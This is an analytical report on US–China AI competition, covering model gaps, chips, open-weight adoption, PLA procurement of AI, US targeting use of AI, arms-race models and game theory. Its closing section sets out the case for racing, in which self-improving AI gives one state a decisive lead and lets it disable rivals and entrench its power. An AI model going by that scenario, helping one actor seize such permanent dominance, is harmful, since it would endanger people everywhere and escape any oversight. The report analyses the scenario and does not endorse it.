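The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder saw some support for this in Kimi K3's uneven results, including a score of 32% on a cyber test where an American model got 76%. The newsletter Interconnects argued that K3 was too good for distillation to explain more than a small part of its performance. Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China publishes more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. Those figures show that Chinese laboratories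 don't need to copy, but not whether Moonshot did. The low cyber score is weaker evidence of distillation now that K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5, although Moonshot could have copied those skills too.

### Chips and computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a sample of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. The sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and both countries have built a great deal since. But the largest American companies still outspend their Chinese counterparts by about five to one, so China is unlikely to have closed the gap.

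China's official figure for its computing power in June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at 16-bit precision. If officials used the same precision, China's total would equal about 2.2 million H100s. That total includes idle centres and mismatched chips.

Domestic chips can explain only some of the recent growth. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have added about 200 exaflops, while China's official capacity rose by about 1,400 in the year to June 2026. The rest must have come from foreign chips, other Chinese makers, higher output in 2026 or generous counting. Kessler had reason to play down Huawei's output, since a low figure suggested the controls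 were working, but the true figure would have to be several times higher than his to change the conclusion. Graylin, who opposes broad controls, also puts Chinese chip technology one to two generations behind.

Chinese companies can stay within months of the frontier despite this partly because much of America's computing power goes to running models for customers, which takes a lot of hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro fills about 3 terabytes, so holding a single copy takes at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Graylin points out that small Chinese models run on laptops and phones, but the Chinese models that are three months behind are larger.

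### Use at home

Many analysts think China is ahead in putting AI to use, but the available figures don't settle it because the two countries count different things. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, puts the number of Chinese users of generative AI at more than 600 million, or over 40% of the population, and the share of larger manufacturers that had adopted AI at more than 30%.

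About a quarter of all American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. That includes small firms, which the Chinese figure leaves out. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The 30% and 25% figures don't establish that Chinese industry is ahead. A factory that inspects parts with a camera and an office that drafts emails with a chatbot both count as users, and neither figure measures how much AI has changed the work.

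### Chinese models abroad

China's lead in open-weight models is much clearer. Graylin reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models derived from them. In April 2026, Chinese models held four of the top six places by usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so its rankings exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since the same person may download a model many times and a single copy may serve many customers.

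A capable model doesn't necessarily attract many users. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model yet but found that few people were downloading it.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Cursor's maker had presented its Composer 2 model as its own before it emerged that the company had built it on Kimi K2.5.

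The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. The warning about removal seems too strong for some uses. Graylin cites data showing that the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025. But a company that has adapted a model to its own data and built products around it would have to redo and retest that work to switch.

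At least some Chinese models are losing their price advantage as they approach the frontier, so price may attract fewer customers to them in future. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. Moonshot was charging nearly four times as much for K3's output as for an earlier Kimi model's.

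### Whether a lead can last

A small gap between the two countries doesn't show what either government wants. It could result from a race between states, from companies competing for customers or from followers imitating quickly. Amazon's best open model is nearly six months behind Anthropic's, for example, but that isn't evidence of the US government's aims.

The size of the gap between the two countries matters to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Graylin argues that it shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls, and concludes that any lead in software is temporary. His latest figure is at the low end of estimates, and the recent trend is flatter than he suggests. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Chinese companies appear to be keeping up with the leaders without overtaking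 them.

At the rate Mozilla measured, a three-month lead lets a closed model handle tasks about one and a half times as long as an open model can. That is worth paying for, but it would hardly let one country dominate another. The lead would matter far more if AI began to speed up its own development. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's rate, and the leader's models could handle tasks more than 40 times as long. The follower might speed up as well, but with much less computing power it could run fewer experiments and fewer copies of its best model. People who expect such an acceleration therefore have reason to care about a three-month lead, and even more about the gap in chips.

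Without such an acceleration, how long the lead lasts may depend on money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-term gap more to economics than to ability. Closed laboratories can improve their models directly from user feedback, and their revenue pays for the next round of training. Moonshot can match a model that Anthropic released three months ago, but to keep doing so it will have to earn or raise enough to pay for ever larger training runs.

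## What the military record shows

In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are covered by American export controls. It wanted to use them with DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, who study the Chinese military at CSET, describes the request. The PLA has published thousands of such requests. They are the best public evidence of what it wants from AI, but much weaker evidence of what it has, because suppliers may fail to deliver and the PLA doesn't advertise its most secret projects.

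### What "intelligentised" warfare means

Chinese military writers describe modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brings in advanced machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and intelligentisation (智能化) adds AI and other emerging technologies. Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to speed up the third stage. When the Washington defence think tank CSBA wrote *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentisation or a formal plan for it. One Chinese theorist expects Star Wars to "become a reality", and some see a rare chance to leapfrog stronger armies.

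*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains the two main concepts in the PLA's doctrine for winning a war. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that let its forces work together. "Multi-domain precision warfare" uses AI to help find the weak points to strike.

Both depend on moving information quickly. Satellites, ships and drones collect data, and software combines it and picks out possible targets. A commander then chooses a target, and its coordinates go to a weapon. The PLA hopes AI will shorten every step. American forces want AI for the same purpose, so the doctrine alone isn't evidence that either side is reacting to the other.

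### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the relevant documents, then read a large subset by hand. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were trials and that the PLA did not expect much from each one.

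Many of the PLA's requests are for naval software, such as programs that combine data from different sensors to track ships, recognise submarines from sonar or help torpedoes home in on a target. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. Other requests are for ways to calculate a satellite's orbit, work out which way it is facing or notice when it moves unexpectedly. Some of these may be for routine space monitoring, because the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects.

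One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In November 2024 the PLA advertised for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied them, though state media have shown armed robot dogs made by Unitree in military drills.

The PLA also wants help with strategic decisions. Some requests are for systems that would predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. If commanders came to rely on such forecasts in a crisis, the effect of an American attempt to de-escalate would depend on how the software processed it as well as how officers understood it.

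In one request for information operations, the PLA describes a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces in video. In another, it asks for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. It also wants software to detect deepfakes. Its cyber requests range from routine network maintenance to tools that trace intrusions to their source.

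This study does not cover logistics, but CSET's earlier study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), did. It listed predictive maintenance, which uses data to repair equipment before it breaks, as one of the PLA's four main uses of AI. The others were intelligence analysis, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles.

### Who wins the contracts

*Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. AI accounted for only about 1.9% of the contracts the PLA made public between April and November that year. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and just 8% of the suppliers were under American export controls or sanctions.

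The follow-up, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used a much larger sample of 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts. It identified 1,560 winners, looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and sorted those 338 into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership.

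Of the 338 vendors, 243 were nontraditional, and as a group they won the most contracts, 764. State-owned companies won far more money, about $243 million compared with $101 million, because their average contract was worth more than four times as much. The biggest winner was the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, drones and command systems and won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system.

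Civilian universities also do this work. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defence contracts in 2023 and 2024. One was for a maritime "kill web", and others involved tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

Many new suppliers seem to have entered military AI under military-civil fusion, without displacing the old state companies. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy caused this, since private firms might have moved into AI contracts anyway as they became better at the technology. Whatever the cause, the number of suppliers makes sanctions harder to use. McFaul said in comments published by CSET that the range of technologies showed Washington's limited ability to constrain China's military modernisation.

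| | *Harnessed Lightning* | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 343 AI-related equipment contracts | 2,857 notices of contracts awarded | More than 9,000 requests to suppliers |
| Period | 2020 | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 |
| Value | Probably more than $1.6 billion a year for all PLA buying of AI | $535.5 million over two years, counting only notices with a price | No total, but mostly small |
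| What it can't show | Secret contracts | Secret contracts, or whether the products worked | Whether anyone delivered, or whether units adopted the results |

The first value in the table is an estimate for the whole PLA and the second is a sum of published prices, so the two don't show that spending fell. More than a quarter of the award notices give no price, and those for research institutions omit it most often. A batch of notices from early 2023 is also missing.

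The PLA published 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, about a fifth more than the 1,039 it published in the same months of 2023. Their value rose by 12.5%. Only these months can be compared between the two years. The growth is quick, but a small change in what the PLA chose to publish could have produced it.

### Commercial models in uniform

The PLA uses the same models that Chinese companies sell or give away to everyone else. Three examples come from requests that McFaul and Bresnick found. In August 2025, one unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model to translate, summarise documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui sought a cyber range, a practice network for hackers and defenders, that would work with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack"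 and "intelligent penetration".

In November 2026 the House committees whose chairs had warned about American companies using Chinese models published similar evidence. They found that the PLA had explored using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks, mainly to write software and run agents. Some uses were harmless, such as generating medical records. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committee chairs had reason to stress the companies' links to the military, since these support the restrictions they want.

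The PLA can use DeepSeek's open models without the company's help, so a military request for them doesn't show that DeepSeek works for the PLA, and sanctions on the company would not take the models away. Chinese military research has also drawn on closed American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers at military and security-linked institutions had distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

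Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one for remote access to Nvidia chips through a supercomputing supplier. Many other requests require Chinese technology, and they can't measure how many American chips the PLA uses. The PLA seems to want American chips, contrary to what Huang suggests, but he may be right that it doesn't depend on them.

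The Pentagon's latest annual report on China's armed forces says that smuggling networks have probably supplied American chips to DeepSeek and Huawei for projects with potential military significance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) says the report also found that China had been catching up in generative AI.

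### What Chinese experts think is holding them back

Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles, 20 of which had PLA-affiliated authors. Most of these experts believed the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

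A lack of usable data is a basic problem for China's military AI. Authors from a naval academy complained that units still wrote some records on paper, so other units could not use them to train AI. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of combat. A model trained on exercises could fail when an enemy behaved differently. Some authors suggested using simulations, getting help from commercial companies, or adopting methods that need fewer examples.

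Testing is hard for a related reason. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the authors said China lacked agreed standards for deciding when a system was good enough. A drone that passes a test alone may still fail in a swarm.

The authors worried about trust in AI more than many Americans might expect. They feared that officers would be unable to understand why an AI system recommended an attack, and that unreliable systems could kill civilians, hit their own side or turn a crisis into a war.

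All the articles date from 2020 to 2022, before the PLA could use models like DeepSeek's. Those models have probably made it easier to translate, search and summarise text, but they have not given China combat data, and they make recommendations even harder to explain.

Bresnick left workforce problems out of that study, but in a later article for the think tank CEPA questioned whether the PLA had enough technically skilled people to build world-class systems, and whether its centralised decision-making would let it use those systems well. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officers. This could backfire, because weak officers are also less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

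Lim (2026) goes further in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, arguing that Xi's purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI have the same cause: Xi does not fully trust his commanders. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Of the six men Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026) report in *PLA Watch #27* that in October the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo.

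Officially, the PLA still insists on human command. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the army's newspaper and counted those that gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. The search shows what the PLA repeatedly says in public, but not what its officers would do in combat. The link to the purges is plausible but unproven, since the PLA wanted AI to help its commanders long before January 2026.

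### The American side

American forces have already used AI on a scale with no public Chinese equivalent. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system run by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

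The war gave the United States combat data, which Chinese experts say China lacks. It also gave both countries an example of what those experts feared, though nobody has yet established what part the software played in the Minab strike.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American armed forces "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". The Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, quotes this in an article that questions whether an AI arms race would make anyone safer. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

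Nine days before that memo, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

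The new command should therefore be running a year before the experts finish. Even a binding text would have to define human control, which is difficult. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to say how much control a person has over a drone that chooses between two trucks. *Harnessed Lightning* found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while military laboratories worked on the target recognition and fire control that such weapons would need.

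### Whom each side is arming against

China appears to plan its forces with the United States in mind. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the PLA measures its concepts and capabilities against the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy". The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a serious rival, but the PLA's own requests for ways to find quiet submarines support this claim, since it would need them much less if it expected to fight only Taiwan.

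Even so, China mostly made these requests to use AI against the American lead in submarines and satellites, which began long before either country bought much AI. That is different from buying AI because the United States bought it.

The Decoder notes that some Chinese projects resemble two American ones: Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones, and CJADC2, a plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services. Copying a rival's programme would be closer to an arms race. But *Harnessed Lightning* found that PLA units were buying autonomous vehicles in 2020, three years before the Pentagon announced Replicator, so Replicator can't have started the Chinese effort, though it may have sped it up.

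Taiwan explains much of the rest. The Pentagon says China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. An invasion or blockade would require the PLA to track ships across a wide area and keep American forces away. FDD's *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) treats Taiwan and the United States as parts of the same problem, and for Chinese planners they probably are. If the United States announced that it would not defend Taiwan, China would still want much of this equipment, but it would have less need for the systems meant to find American submarines.

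The war in Ukraine has clearly interested the PLA as well. One unit asked for AI to translate Ukrainian documents and images quickly. The request is weak evidence of what the PLA has bought because of the war, though any army that watched drones transform the war would want more of them.

Some of the demand comes from inside China, such as the demand for deepfake equipment for Tibet and for software to check whether phone users are visiting gambling sites. American purchases don't explain this demand, or Chinese leaders' distrust of their own officers.

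American officials speak more openly about responding to China. In 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, she presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon began Maven, by contrast, in 2017 to sort through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, and used it most heavily against Iran.

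Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in military AI is accelerating around the world, including among smaller powers that hope to catch up. The United States and China would probably both be buying military AI even if they were on good terms. Their rivalry affects what they buy and how urgently. The public evidence of this is better on the American side, where officials have to justify their budgets to Congress.

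### Is the spending large enough?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) starts from the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two roughly comparable countries both increase military spending at abnormal rates because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and arms race growth at above 10% and sometimes as much as 25%. In Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, each side's spending also responds to the other's.

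Scharre accepts that the United States and China are rivals of comparable strength, but he argues that military spending on AI is too small to call their rivalry an arms race. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or about 0.7% of the total. Private companies spend much more on AI, but Scharre argues that including them would weaken the case for an "arms" race, because most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

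The share has grown since then but is still small. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that AI made up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. Even if the total budget had not grown, that would mean AI spending had risen by more than 40%. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.4% of the total, though much of that would pay for the vehicles themselves. The new command could push the figure much higher.

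Estimates of military AI spending depend heavily on what people count. *Harnessed Lightning* judged that the PLA's AI spending in 2020, at $1.6 billion or more, was roughly equal to American spending, yet the Bloomberg figure for the same year is three times as large. MIT Technology Review reported an earlier CSET estimate that most of China's AI money was going to non-military research, while the United States planned to spend most of its government AI budget on defence. The published Chinese contracts from 2023 and 2024 total about $270 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of a $300 billion military budget. If secret contracts made the total ten times larger, it would still be about 1% of that budget.

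Those who see a military build-up reply that AI is the wrong thing to measure. The Pentagon describes a "historic military buildup" that includes nuclear weapons, ships, long-range missiles and cyber forces. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to reorder the sources of military power. On this view, AI matters because it makes all other weapons more effective, and software that costs $1 million could improve missiles that cost billions.

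Price can be a poor measure of military AI's value. The PLA can download a DeepSeek model for free, so a contract for using it shows only part of what the model is worth. Scharre's distinction between private AI and weapons has also become harder to make. Private investors paid for most of the development of Anthropic's Claude. Maven reportedly ran Claude during the Iran war, although Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know what role, if any, it had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

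The wider build-up still doesn't clearly meet Wallace's definition. According to the Pentagon, China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since 2013, the first full year of Xi's term as Party leader. Doubling over 12 years means growth of about 6% a year before inflation, which is substantial for so long a period but well below 10%. Growth in total spending could be closer to 10% if the spending China doesn't announce has grown much faster. China and the United States could also be in an arms race in missiles or nuclear weapons without being in one over AI.

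Scharre prefers to call military AI an "adoption competition", won by the armed force that learns to use the technology well. He thinks it could still be dangerous because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. If one side automates its decisions to act faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both could end up with less control over a war and no advantage, even if neither raised its budget by 10% a year.

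Haste can also lead to accidents. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The PLA now wants some AI systems within three to six months, while Chinese experts say the country lacks standards for testing them. The Pentagon has given itself ten months to get its new command running.

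## What theory and past arms races suggest

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, produced the best-known mathematical model of arms races. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

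Here x and y are the levels of arms in two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.

- ky and lx are the reactions. A country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k and l measure how strongly each one reacts.
- ax and by are what Richardson called fatigue. Arms are expensive to keep up, so the more a country already has, the more the cost holds it back.
- g and h are grievances, meaning reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's arms, such as an old territorial dispute. They are negative for a country that is content.

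If kl is less than ab, costs outweigh reactions and both countries settle at a steady level. If kl is greater than ab, each increase provokes a larger one and the race escalates without limit.

Suppose two identical countries have a = b = 0.2 and grievances worth $5 billion a year each. With k = l = 0.1, each country's arms level off at $50 billion. With k = l = 0.3, they grow without limit, by about 10% a year plus whatever the grievances add. Wallace would start to call it an arms race at roughly that 10% rate.

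The runaway condition doesn't include grievances, so two countries with no wish to attack each other can still end up in a runaway race if they react strongly and their arms have already passed a certain level. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggression is really defensiveness. In his terms, people mistake a large k for a large g.

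Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, using the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. He thought trade between the two alliances created enough goodwill to offset about £195 million of arms spending. Spending above that level roughly doubled every year.

| £ million | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined budgets | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
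| Growth on the year before | | 2.8% | 4.9% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| Amount above 195 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 43.7 | 94.0 |

The fit is impressive, but it rests on four year-to-year changes, and Richardson chose the £195 million figure to fit them. Smith also points out that spending can grow exponentially without any reaction between rivals, for instance because each country's arms industry lobbies for more. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. The closest match was India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down about the time both became nuclear powers.

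The model is still useful for thinking about goals. Suppose that costs are negligible and each country aims for some multiple of its rival's arms. The race escalates without limit if the product of the two multiples is more than one. If one country wants twice as much as its rival, both can be satisfied if the rival is content with half, but not if the rival wants to match it. If each wants only to match the other, the race doesn't escalate without limit. The American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance and Xi's wish for superiority or advantage in AI look incompatible in this way, at least if both governments mean the same kind of lead.

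### What can be measured for AI

| Term | Possible measure for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arms (x, y) | Military AI budgets, chips or test scores | Estimates of military AI spending vary several-fold with what people count |
| Reaction (k, l) | Changes in one country after the other's moves | There are only a few years of data, and both countries also react to commercial progress |
| Fatigue (a, b) | The money, electricity and chips that AI uses | Companies bear most of the cost, and some of them earn it back |
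| Grievance (g, h) | Disputes over Taiwan, sanctions and trade | They have no natural unit |

Costs are easier to measure than each country's reactions to the other, but the claim of an arms race depends on those reactions. For example, both governments paid more attention to AI after ChatGPT appeared. A researcher who compared only their budgets could easily conclude that they were responding to each other rather than to ChatGPT.

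Copying makes this harder, because Chinese companies can use the methods that American companies publish, so American progress raises Chinese capability directly. In the data, this would look like a strong Chinese reaction even if nobody in Beijing felt threatened. Richardson's equations also have no term for holding a rival back, which is the purpose of American export controls. We can therefore use the model to decide what evidence to look for, but nobody can yet calculate whether kl exceeds ab for AI.

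### A game between two states

Richardson's countries react without thinking ahead. Game theory asks what a government should do if it does think ahead but can't be sure what its rival will choose. Suppose that each government can either race to AGI or show restraint, and that the results are worth this much to one of them:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

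If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better only if 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, so p must be above one half.

If a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will show restraint, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.2. If the estimate falls to 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 1.8. That change alone makes racing the better choice, even though both governments still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

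A security dilemma can start when one country builds a huge data centre to serve its own companies and its rival can't tell what it is for. The rival becomes less confident that the first country will show restraint, so it starts to race. The first country sees this and races too. Each ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 4, and each can point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to worry.

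If officials in Washington wrongly believe that China is racing, they have reason to race, which then gives China reason to race too. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

However, reassurance helps only if the prize for racing alone is small enough. If that prize rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one more than restraint, whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing even though both would prefer mutual restraint. With a prize of 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

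| Value of racing alone | Restraint is better if the chance that the rival restrains is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 67% |
| 4 or more | Never |

So people can agree entirely about China's intentions and still disagree about policy. Someone who expects the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world will put the prize at 5 or far higher, while someone who expects rivals to catch up within months will put it at 2 or 3.

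Even with a prize of 5, restraint can be worthwhile if the two countries face the same choice repeatedly. A country that races alone gains one extra point now (5 instead of 4), but if its rival then races for ever, it loses three points in every later round (1 instead of 4). Restraint is then worthwhile for any government that values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. This holds only if there is a next round, and a decisive strategic advantage would end the game. That is another reason it matters so much whether AI can provide one.

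### What the published models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, in which developers compete for superintelligence and can go faster by neglecting safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Competition makes catastrophe more likely, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can too, because a developer that knows it is level with its rival also knows that neglecting safety could decide the race. This result is worrying for the contest between the United States and China, where the best models are a few months apart and outsiders publish the scores.

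*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, considers what countries believe about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive, as well as the returns on AI investment before then. If returns from AI products add just one point to the value of racing in the game above, whether or not the rival races, then racing is always the better choice. To hold back, a government would have to give up useful products as well as the more distant benefits of AGI, and few governments would. Restraint would be easier to agree on if it applied only to the most dangerous systems and left ordinary AI products alone.

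Roussel and colleagues ask when pausing work on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They assume that pausing is safe and that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In a simplified version of their calculation, a state is certain to win the race if it continues and certain to lose if it pauses. If the winner takes everything, the state should pause only if it thinks catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, the threshold falls to 3.7 times.

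They also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. In one of their four scenarios, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake, which is the outcome American supporters of racing worry about. Two of the authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the paper describes the current room for a moratorium as limited. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

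None of these models can show which game the United States and China are playing, because that depends on the payoffs, which the researchers have to assume. A government may also be wrong about the payoffs, and two governments may think they are playing different games.

### The case for racing

The argument for racing begins with AI that can do AI research. Once such systems do most of the research, progress no longer depends on the number of human experts, and each generation helps build the next. A small lead could then grow until nobody could catch up. In the argument as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, which might include vast swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear deterrence fail. With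 these, it can stop every other country's AI programme, by threat or force, and make its position permanent.

In a series of essays in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent by using machines to watch and control its population. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing advanced AI first.

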